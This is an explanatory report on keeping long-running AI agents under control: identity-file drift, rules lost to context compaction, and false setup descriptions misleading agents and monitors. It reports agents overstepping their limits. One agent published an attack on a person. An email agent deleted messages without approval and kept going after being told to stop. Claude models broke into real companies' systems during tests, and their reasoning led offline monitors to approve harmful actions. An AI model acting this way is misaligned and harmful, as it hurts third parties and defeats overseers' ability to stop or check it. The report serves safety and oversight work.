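Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. The 75% includes both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative identity file and then paid little attention, and the possibility that the agent made the file combative through its own edits.

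Several clues suggest that the operator wrote the file's unusual lines. Some, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", contain mistakes that sound human. The operator also called the project a social experiment and had reason to play down their own part, and the file instructed the agent to report any edits to the user. Other evidence suggests that the agent wrote them. The default file invites the agent to edit it, many lines read like AI writing, and the operator gave little guidance. The agent had also read other agents' posts on Moltbook. Shambaugh thought it most likely that the operator and the agent each wrote some of the lines.

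OpenClaw's guide weakens one of these clues, the file's AI-like style. It includes a prompt that owners can paste into their agent to make it rewrite `SOUL.md` with stronger opinions, less hedging and some swearing. Six of the nine "Core Truths" in MJ Rathbun's file closely match that prompt, and a seventh matches the default file. These seven lines may read like AI writing because they came from a published text, so their style is poor evidence that the agent thought of them. The guide is undated, and the operator may never have used the prompt. If they did, the agent rewrote the file at their request.

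Neither text contains the two lines that the operator couldn't date. The misspelling "ammendment" after "Champion Free Speech" suggests that a person typed that line, but "Don't stand down" has no similar clue about who wrote it.

Deleted lines may have mattered too. The default file that Wilson and colleagues used in April included instructions to be careful with anything public and, when in doubt, to ask before acting externally. MJ Rathbun's file had neither instruction. If the February default included them, either a person or the agent removed them. The guide's prompt includes an instruction for the agent to delete every rule that sounds corporate, which could have led to their removal.

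A change history would have answered most of these questions. By 20 December 2025, OpenClaw's workspace template advised owners to use Git, a program that records what changed in each saved version of a file, when, and under whose name. If the operator and the agent had saved their edits under separate names, the history would have shown who added "Don't stand down" and when. But the template's sample commands saved only `AGENTS.md`, so an owner who copied them exactly would have had no history of `SOUL.md`.

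Git also accepts whatever name and date it is given, and anyone with full access can rewrite the record. A copy sent automatically to a server that neither the operator nor the agent can alter would be stronger evidence. Even that copy couldn't show which model wrote the attack or whether the operator ordered it. Showing that the operator ordered it would require the messages between the operator and the agent.

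### What the identity file changes

Wilson and colleagues' experiment with thirteen agents on Moltbook was a more controlled test of what such a file can do. The table shows the range across the four agents in each group. Disagreement phrases include mild ones such as "however" as well as "I disagree".

| What differed from the default agent | Words per post or comment | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities visited |
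|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one agent) | 92 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Identity file | 9 to 261 | 3.2 to 32.7 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 13.6 to 20.2 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules | 66 to 93 | 4.8 to 7.0 | 4 to 11 |

An identity file written to make an agent argumentative tripled the agent's rate of disagreement. In one case, changing only the model nearly doubled that rate, so MJ Rathbun's model changes could also have affected its tone.

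The operating rules varied how freely the agent could act and whether it kept its memory. Of the two agents told to check each action first, the one without memory visited eleven communities and the one with memory visited four. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't form habits, but each setting had only one agent, so the difference could be due to chance.

The prompts that started each session also differed. The default agent and those with new identity files received a reminder to follow `SOUL.md`, while the agents with different models did not. The reminder may have strengthened the effect of the identity files, and the comparison between models doesn't isolate the effect of the model.

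Wilson and colleagues withheld write access to `SOUL.md` because of reported personality drift, but they cite only Shambaugh's account, which leaves open whether MJ Rathbun edited its file. The precaution was still sound because the comparison needed each file to stay the same for a week. They leave self-editing agents to future work.

### Experiments with self-edited files

Very few experiments have tracked changes to identity files that agents can edit. Three from 2026 come close, but none followed a working agent over months of ordinary use.

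Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, placed 25 simulated agents in a desert with little water. Each had a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a second copy that it could revise. The harness offered a revision only after the agent had stored enough important memories to reach a threshold. Five of the 25 agents revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, and only one did at the highest. Each threshold had only one short run, but the result fits the design, since an owner can reduce self-editing by offering agents fewer chances to revise.

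In a separate set of runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues warn that a new boundary in the text doesn't show that the agent behaves differently. The prompt also showed both profiles side by side, which may have suggested that the agent should change.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values. Across six tasks, agents told to prefer bold changes scored higher than agents told to be cautious. In the main experiment, software restored the original statement before every session. When the agents could revise their statements, the differences in scores shrank as the best statements lost some of their advantage and the worst improved. Self-editing can therefore weaken the effect of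 an owner's choice of values, whether that choice was good or bad.

Restoring a file may not restore the agent. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's self-description from careful to decisive, let it store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then put the original description back. A second model scored how decisive the answers were:

| Self-description | Stored memories | Score |
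|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

About two-thirds of the change remained, since (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. Tallam used only five tasks and an older model, GPT-4.1 mini. The experiment also had no agent that kept the original description throughout while storing memories of the same users, so the users' preferences alone could explain the result. Whatever the cause, an owner who restores `SOUL.md` but leaves the memories in place may still have a changed agent.

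### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only file | Stops the agent from editing the file | Changes in memory or model |
| Approval of proposed edits | Lets a person reject an edit before it takes effect | Edits that the person approves without reading closely |
| Version history | Shows what changed, when and under whose name | Edits that nobody saved to the history; it blocks nothing |
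| File hash | Reveals any difference from the approved file | What the difference means; changes outside the file |
| Fixed questions | Reveal changed behaviour, whatever the cause | Rare behaviour and subjects that no question covers |

Making a file read-only protects it only if the agent can't reverse the setting. OpenClaw typically runs with its owner's full privileges, so the agent could restore its own write access. It is safer to keep the approved copy under a separate account and have the harness load it at the start of each session, much as Liang and colleagues restored their value statements.

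Approval also needs software support. Wang and colleagues told agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing identity or memory files. Unwanted edits fell from 87% to 5% of attempts, but legitimate updates fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The researchers checked the files after each request, so an update still awaiting approval would probably have counted as blocked. A better design would have the agent write its proposal to a separate file, show the owner the changed lines and the reason for them, and copy only approved edits into the live file.

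A file hash is the same kind of fingerprint that the inventory records. The harness should compute it from the text it is about to load and compare it with an approved value that the agent can't change.

*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) proposes recording an agent's answers to the fixed questions as a baseline, asking the questions again later, and raising an alarm if the answers differ by more than a set amount. Menon hasn't tested the method. It reduces the answers to a short code before comparing them. An ordinary file hash isn't useful for this because changing one word produces a completely different code. Alternatively, a person or a second model can score each answer against a written standard.

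### One agent, two kinds of change

Suppose the online shop's refund agent has an identity file that includes the line "Always ask staff before replying to a complaint in public." Every Monday the owner asks a copy of the agent 20 questions, ten times each. One of the questions describes an angry public review.

One week an edit changes "Always" to "Usually", and the agent now replies without asking in 5% of such cases. The chance that all ten answers look right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the questions probably won't reveal the change. The owner would need to ask 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer. However small the edit, the hash no longer matches at the start of the next session, and the version history shows which word changed.

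The owner restores the line. Over the next month, the agent saves notes about staff who praised quick refunds. The identity file doesn't change, so its hash matches every day. Another question describes a customer who reports a missing parcel that the courier recorded as delivered. The agent used to ask for more information in 9 of 10 answers, and now asks in 3.

For a single question, a gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Across 20 questions, the chance of at least one such gap is about a third, so the owner should repeat the question before acting. If the gap persists, the owner can look for the cause by running the questions on a copy of the agent without the new notes, and then on a copy with the previous model.

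Each run should begin in a fresh session because an agent's manner can also shift within a long one, as *ContextEcho* (2026) reports. Running the questions on a copy of the agent keeps them out of the working agent's memory. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) adds that an agent can pass today's tests and still respond less to correction after its next edit. The owner should therefore rerun the questions after every approved edit and include some that test whether the agent changes course when corrected.

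### When agents can revise their own files

A frozen identity file can still become outdated. It may tell an agent to defer to a manager who has left, or to be informal with customers after the company has moved into banking. Owners are often slow to make the needed updates, as the many unrevised files in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' study suggest. An agent that receives the same correction from users every day is well placed to propose an edit, which saves its owner work.

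One compromise is to divide the file. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes a stable core identity, to which the audit record attaches, and a surface persona that the agent can change freely. But the surface includes both tone and instructions, and "Don't stand down" could easily pass as tone. Wilson and colleagues' argumentative agent also shows that a change of personality can affect how an agent treats others, so edits to style may not be harmless.

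*L3M* (2026) describes a design in which each agent edits its own copy of a shared identity, and a person decides which improvements to publish to the shared version. This protects the other agents from a bad edit, but the agent that made the edit can act on it immediately.

How freely an agent may edit its identity file should depend on what else it can do. If it only drafts text for its owner, a protected version history and regular review of the changes may be enough. If it can publish, spend money or contact strangers, a person should approve every edit before it takes effect, including edits to tone. The owner also needs a way to undo an edit and remove the memories the agent stored while that edit was in effect. Someone also has to read the agent's reports. MJ Rathbun's file still contained the instruction to tell the user about changes, but its operator had told the agent to provide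 updates through a blog.

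## Keeping rules in force during long sessions

Compaction can drop a rule from a running agent's context while `AGENTS.md` stays as the team approved it. An auditor who reads only the file can therefore be wrong about which rules the agent has. Rules that a user typed into the conversation are at greater risk because they may not be in any file.

### Where compaction can lose a rule

Suppose the online shop's refund agent starts the day with the message "Draft refunds, but don't send any until I approve them" and then reads several hundred orders. Compaction goes roughly as follows:

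1. The context nears its limit. Most harnesses act when it is about 90% to 95% full, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
2. The harness asks a model to summarise the work so far. The model records which orders remain, because the agent needs that to continue, and may leave out the approval rule.
3. The harness builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary, any recent messages it keeps and any files it reloads. The approval rule was never in a file, so reloading can't restore it.
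4. At the next compaction, the model summarises the earlier summary. The rule can't return unless somebody repeats it.

How compaction affects a rule depends on which file the rule is in. Anthropic says that Claude Code reloads the main `CLAUDE.md` after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain paths, and `CLAUDE.md` files in subfolders, enter the context as part of the conversation, so compaction summarises them with the rest of it. An OpenClaw code change titled *make post-compaction context sections configurable* lets owners choose which sections of `AGENTS.md` the harness repeats after compaction. The defaults were "Session Startup" and "Red Lines", so an owner who renames a heading should check that the setting still matches.

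OpenClaw also keeps the full conversation on disk. An auditor who reads it will find the approval rule there, although the model may no longer have the rule in its context.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot, which shows four messages sent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

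Yue wrote that the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which she said lost the instruction. Her account is first-hand, but the cause is her own diagnosis, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her. She also said she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might have missed one, and hadn't worked that part out. None of these accounts includes the compaction summary, which would show whether compaction kept the rule.

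The agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, and the lost approval rule doesn't explain why. An owner needs a way to halt an agent even if the model doesn't act on a message.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause such deletions. They gave a similar request and the rule "don't act until I tell you to" to an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them.

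The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary left out the rule, and in 2 of the 25 (8%) where the summary included it. The 100 sessions combined 20 random starts with five wordings of the scripted message, so they aren't fully independent, but the experiment makes Yue's explanation plausible.

### How often rules disappear

| Rules tested | Share still in the summary |
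|---|---|
| 15 rules inserted into long assembled or recorded sessions (Wang and colleagues) | 17% on average |
| 126 constraints from real software bug reports (Wang and colleagues) | At most 28.6% |
| Three rules against cheating on a programming task (Salle and colleagues) | 69% after one compaction, 36% by the tenth |
| 269 instructions from real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 81% |

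The 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for current coding agents. Wang and colleagues mostly used small open models to write the summaries, and many of their long sessions were separate conversations on similar topics joined together. The 81% figure is a better guide to ordinary use because it comes from people working with Claude Code, but it covers only 44 sessions, and a model judged whether each instruction had survived.

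The loss rate varied widely by kind of instruction. In the real sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, 35.9% about how to work, and 36.8% about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by reading its own files, but a prohibition given in conversation may not be recorded anywhere else.

If each compaction independently lost 36.8% of prohibitions, only about 25% (0.632³) would survive three compactions. Actual losses may slow over repeated compactions. In the programming task, a constant loss of 31% per compaction would have removed 97% of the rules by the tenth, but the summaries had lost only 64%. Differences between models may partly explain this gap, since Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The models had been explicitly instructed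 to keep constraints in their summaries.

An overseer who watches only the quality of the work may not notice that an agent has lost its rules. Among the models that compacted regularly, the two with the largest context windows scored about the same however often they compacted. Salle and colleagues did not find that lost rules led to cheating, because the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction.

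### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect on behaviour more directly. In each of nine tasks, an agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and worked through unrelated requests. The harness then compacted the history, and a user asked for something the rule prohibited. A program checked whether the agent's final action had the forbidden effect.

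Across seven models, agents never broke the rule when the full history was in the context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given a rule. In a larger set of cases, including some where deliberate attacks had shaped the summary, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where it survived compaction and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern, with no violations when the summary kept the constraints and an 87% violation rate when it omitted them.

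Chen made the summaries very short, which raises the figures. Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 lowered the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23%. The 30% figure therefore shows what can happen under tight compression and isn't an estimate for a typical agent.

Compaction most affected rules specific to one organisation, raising violations of them by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6 points. Models are trained to refuse some dangerous requests, but a company's spending limit is available to them only in their context.

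The model that writes the summary can matter more than the agent's own model. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. OpenClaw lets owners choose a separate model for compaction, so the inventory should record that model too.

Avoiding compaction wouldn't remove the problem entirely. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that agents follow prohibitions less reliably in long contexts but continue to follow instructions to do something.

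### Changes of manner

An agent's manner can change during a long session even if its rules stay in the context. To measure this, *ContextEcho* copied a coding session at 12 points and in each copy asked the model unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the manner of a cautious, impersonal assistant. *ContextEcho* compared these scores with those for the same model's answers after meaningless text of the same length.

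Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session. A model that normally said it had no preference might instead choose Python. This change of style doesn't show that the agent would break a rule.

The comparison between models is based on one session of 9,643 steps, recorded in Claude Code, so most of the models were continuing a conversation another model had produced. In a check across 57 sessions, the average gap was only 0.165 points, and judges from five model families disagreed about its direction. The change usually appeared early and did not grow over time. Compaction did not reliably reset it, since scores moved by an average of only 0.03 points across 169 compactions.

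A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to near the top score. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences and gave an example of a correctly formatted command. The result is weaker than it appears because the reminder supplied the answers that the judge rewarded. On other formatting tasks, the reminder improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no more than a placebo exchange that didn't mention identity did. It also raised the scores of models that had barely changed. The reminder would conflict with an identity file that asks for strong opinions.

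*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives more alarming figures, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, but they all come from 847 simulated workflows. The paper's limitations section mentions data from financial services and observation windows of 18 months, but these were also simulated. Rath identified drifted workflows using an index that includes human interventions, so the finding that they needed more interventions is partly circular. An owner can't use these figures to decide how soon to restart a real agent.

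### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it does | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reload files after compaction | Restores the current text from disk | Tokens at each compaction | Rules given in conversation; files the harness doesn't reload |
| Keep rules outside the summary | Adds the exact wording back each time | About 47 tokens for one rule in Chen's test; software to find the rules | Rules that nobody stated outright |
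| Enforce rules in the harness | Blocks the action whatever the model has read | Writing and updating each check; some legitimate work blocked | Rules that need judgement; other routes to the same action |
| Restart the session | Clears the old conversation and loads the startup files | Lost knowledge of the task; time to write a handover note | Rules that were only in the old conversation |

The simplest way to keep standing rules in force is to put them in a file that the harness reloads. Anthropic advises moving any rule that must survive compaction to the main `CLAUDE.md`. Reloading also brings back any stale lines in the file.

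Rules given in conversation need the second remedy. Chen's version, called pinning, stores each rule separately and inserts it word for word after every compaction. It reduced violations to zero for all seven models, and agents still completed 99% of permitted actions in a separate test. Even with pinning, a message that impersonated the operator and claimed to cancel the rule led to violations in 17% of runs.

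A person or program has to identify a rule before the harness can store it. Wang and colleagues used a small model that read only the user's messages and added each constraint it found to a list. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96% on questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%. Scanning 100,000 tokens of context took at most 13 seconds on average.

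A stored rule can become stale. "Don't send any until I approve them" should stop applying once the owner approves the refunds, but a harness that keeps inserting it may make the agent ask for approval again. Each stored rule therefore needs a condition for removing it.

Having the rule in the context doesn't guarantee compliance. When Wang and colleagues repeated the approval rule in the first message after compaction, unauthorised deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. Enforcing the rule in the harness is safer for actions that nobody can undo. Claude Code can run a program before each tool call, and Anthropic recommends this for blocking an action regardless of the model's output. The check must cover every route to the action. Yue's agent worked through the command line, so a block on a separate email tool would not have stopped it, but a credential that could read emails and not delete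 them would have.

Restarting an agent between tasks does less harm than restarting it halfway through one. In *ContextEcho*, text from the real session made three models' next tool calls more accurate when they continued the same task, but the benefit nearly disappeared when the task changed. Before restarting, the owner should copy any rule that still applies into a file or the opening message of the new session.

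Compacting earlier is a less certain fix. In Wang and colleagues' tests, some summarisers kept about 90% of rules when the context held only 10,000 tokens. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often, and in Chen's tests violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds.

### Checking a running session

Claude Code's `/context` command lists the instruction files in the current context. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes a similar command that also shows the exact text of the latest summary, so an overseer can check whether it includes a rule. If a harness shows neither the files nor the summary, the owner can force a compaction in a test session, tell the agent to continue, and see whether it deletes a dummy email without approval.

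A single run in which an agent deletes no emails is weak evidence that it still has the rule. In the inbox experiment, agents that had lost the rule deleted emails in only 37% of sessions. At that rate, an owner would need seven independent runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a deletion.

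## How false information about the setup misleads agents and monitors

An agent can follow every rule in its context and still do harm because the context also contains a false statement about its surroundings. The best-documented cases come from security tests of Anthropic's Claude models, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each model had to retrieve secret text from a made-up company's computers, and Anthropic told it in its prompt that the setting was a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had left internet access open, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, knew this. The models broke into the systems of real organisations.

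These were test environments, not long-lived deployments. The models had instructions to attack, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards its released models have, so an ordinary office agent is unlikely to do the same. The same mechanism applies to long-lived agents, though, because people relied on a written description that nobody had checked against the system. Anthropic doesn't say whether the line about internet access was ever true of these environments, so I call it false rather than stale.

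Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The table shows how each model's written reasoning treated the systems it entered.

| Model | What happened | How the model described the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took and altered data at a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
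| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised the company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's systems | Part of the exercise |

Other parts of the setup also failed. The research model's assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task with a command, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended.

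### How the first search missed an incident

Anthropic began looking after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the search grew:

1. In July, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs in which it believed a model could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents within two days.
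2. In August, staff were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They noticed a set of transcripts that the July search had missed, and these runs had internet access too.
3. A scan of that set uncovered the fourth incident, which dated from January.
4. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

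The transcript of the fourth incident was not among the original 141,000, so reading those more carefully could not have revealed it. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for transcripts, partly for speed, and the agent missed the set that contained this one. The review also started from Anthropic's beliefs about which runs could have had internet access, and mistaken beliefs about access had caused the incidents. The investigation had the same weakness as monitoring with incomplete coverage.

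The missing transcripts affected the conclusions as well as the count. In July, Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April, three months too late. An overseer who receives a report of three incidents in 141,000 runs should ask how the investigators chose the runs and what other record they checked the list against.

Preparing the files for METR happened to provide such a check. The search that followed covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the first, but the only incident missing from the July report came from the same evaluation partner as the other three. After finding a problem, it makes sense to confirm that the most closely related records are complete before searching more widely.

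The final search found all four known incidents, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The first stage of the final search looked for traces of network use, which don't depend on what the model thought it was doing. The second stage used Claude to read the transcripts, and Anthropic's tests show that the reasoning in a transcript can mislead a model reading it.

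### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup for the incidents, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it also blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning (reading evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

| Question | July | September |
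|---|---|---|
| Why did the models attack real systems? | They believed the systems were part of the exercise | That belief was often poorly justified, and some models ignored the question of permission |
| What was the main evidence? | What the models did and wrote | Also follow-up questions, re-runs with edited evidence and analysis of the models' internal activity |
| Why did the research model stop? | It recognised that its target was real, an encouraging sign | Stopping may have been lucky, since it stopped in only 5.5% of re-runs |
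| Was the misconfiguration a cause? | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. Mythos 5 had noticed early that the systems might be real, and had written that publishing the software would be unacceptable if they were. Within one more step, it decided that the internet was simulated. One reason it gave was that the computers showed a date in 2026. The date was correct, but a model's sense of the present comes from training data that are always somewhat out of date.

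To test whether Mythos 5 could have interpreted the evidence better, Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the incident. For the research model, the figures were 66% for the copies and 31% for the original model during the period when it was debating whether the internet was real.

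Part of the gap between the working model and the separate copies could have arisen without any bias on the model's part. The copies didn't have the earlier context, which included the false statement about internet access. Anthropic also asked them directly whether each result was real, while the working model had to raise the question itself.

Other evidence is harder to explain that way. Anthropic paused copies of the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15%, even though signs that the systems were real had kept accumulating. The model also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27%, compared with 13%).

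Compaction also changed the answers. The share that acknowledged real effects fell to near zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second. An agent's stated view of its surroundings can therefore change at compaction even if the surroundings stay the same.

### Re-running the incidents with edited evidence

Anthropic's most useful experiments restarted a model from a point inside its transcript after changing what it had just read:

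| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the systems were real | It acknowledged that they might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from 11%, but acted outside the test environment about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating outright that a host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of re-runs |
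| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task | It stopped in 90% of re-runs if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It acted against the company in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the company denying access | It acted in 23%, almost always only reading data |
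| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | It never acted |
| Research model | A statement, placed in its own reasoning, that the target was real | It always stopped |

Hints that it was not in a simulation changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings far more than what it did. If its actions had rested entirely on a sincere belief that it was in a simulation, evidence against that belief should have reduced them. This result is the strongest support for the September explanation. However, plain statements did change its actions, which suggests that the setup also mattered.

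Opus 4.7, by contrast, already described the company as real, so more evidence of that made almost no difference. Its problem was that it assumed it had permission, and it stopped when given evidence about permission.

These re-runs have limits. They began after the models had taken many steps, and those steps may have encouraged more of the same behaviour. Anthropic also used a model to simulate tool results in the longer re-runs and relied heavily on models to grade the outcomes. Its analysis of the models' internal activity suggested that Mythos 5 may have had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic considers that evidence weak.

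### How much a correct description would have prevented

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is very likely right, since the models used an open connection and didn't have to break out. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction noting that the models did not "escape".

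Correcting the prompt but leaving the internet connection open would probably have prevented less than closing the connection. Two of the four models did not rely on believing they were in a simulation. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated. Telling these two models that they had internet access would not have changed their assumption about what they were permitted to do. In July, Anthropic thought a clear list of systems in and out of scope would likely have kept the models off the internet. In the re-runs of Opus 4.7, only the operator's note reduced its actions to zero, which suggests that a prohibition works better than a factual correction.

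Even a clear prohibition might have lost its effect over a long run. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, and a reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns. Repeating the limits during a run would help, but blocking access in the harness or the network would be safer. Anthropic did not rerun a whole incident from the start with a corrected prompt, so the share of the harm that the correction would have prevented is unknown.

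In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, the testers knew that agents had internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately allowed access so that agents could download tools, but hadn't told them to stay within particular limits online. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that tested Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

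In some runs AISI observed, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the exercise without leaving the intended scope. But the same behaviour also appeared in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

Training also affects how much damage a false description does. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. These rates may overstate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models that called the setting simulated were also correct in this exercise. Still, an owner who switches to a better-behaved model may reduce the harm from a false description while leaving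 the description in place.

### What the monitors caught

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One was an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts of the agent's reasoning and actions after the fact. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considered the most serious of the three. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's statement that the setting was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

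Hiding the reasoning from the monitor won't work in every case. In the research model's case, the monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results, and raised an alarm only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had harmed a real company. It is sensible to review each transcript once with the reasoning and once without, and to investigate if either review raises an alarm.

Live monitors, which check an action before it runs, did better overall. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour, though it gives no detection rate. It built them after the July incidents to look for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. A monitor can check for both without determining whether the people and companies at the other end are real, which may matter more than the speed of the check.

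Claude Code's auto mode, a general-purpose safeguard that also checks actions before they run, was less consistent. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests the research model's work looked like a normal security exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. A live monitor can therefore make the same mistake as an offline one if its instructions describe the kind of work but not which systems it may touch.

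### When an agent and its monitor share an error

A monitor judges an agent's action using information about the environment. For example, deleting a record is harmless in a test copy of a database but may be a serious error in the live one. If the monitor gets this information from the agent's reasoning, or from the same document that misled the agent, it will tend to approve the agent's mistakes.

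Suppose the online shop's refund agent has an instruction file that describes its payment account as a test account. Staff have since connected the agent to the live account without updating the file. The agent sends a $4,000 refund to test a new form and writes that no money will move. A monitor that reads the file and the agent's note has good reason to approve the refund.

Adding a second monitor doesn't help much if it reads the same file. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent. But here both would accept the refund because they rely on the same false information, so their combined miss rate for errors caused by the file could be close to 100%. Asking the payment provider whether the account is live would help more than adding another monitor.

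The facts worth checking separately are those that determine whether an action is harmful or permitted:

| Question | Description that may be wrong | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent reach the internet? | A line in the prompt | Connection tests from every machine the agent can use; network logs |
| Is this a live system or a test copy? | The instruction file | The provider's record for the account |
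| Which systems may the agent touch? | The agent's reading of its task | A list that the owner keeps where the agent can't edit it |
| Is the service the agent needs still running? | The task description | An automatic check, repeated during the run |
| Can the agent end the task? | A command named in the prompt | A trial of the command before the run |

The first row includes the words "every machine" because the research model reached the internet through the machines it had been assigned to attack. A test from the model's own starting point could have found no connection and missed the open route.

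Software should collect these facts at the start of a session and again during it, record the time of each check, and pass the results to the monitor through a channel the agent can't write to. The monitor also needs an instruction to trust these results over what the agent says about the setup. If the payment provider reports a live account and the instruction file describes a test account, the harness should pause the agent and alert the owner, who can correct whichever is wrong. If a check fails to run, it is safer to treat the system as live.

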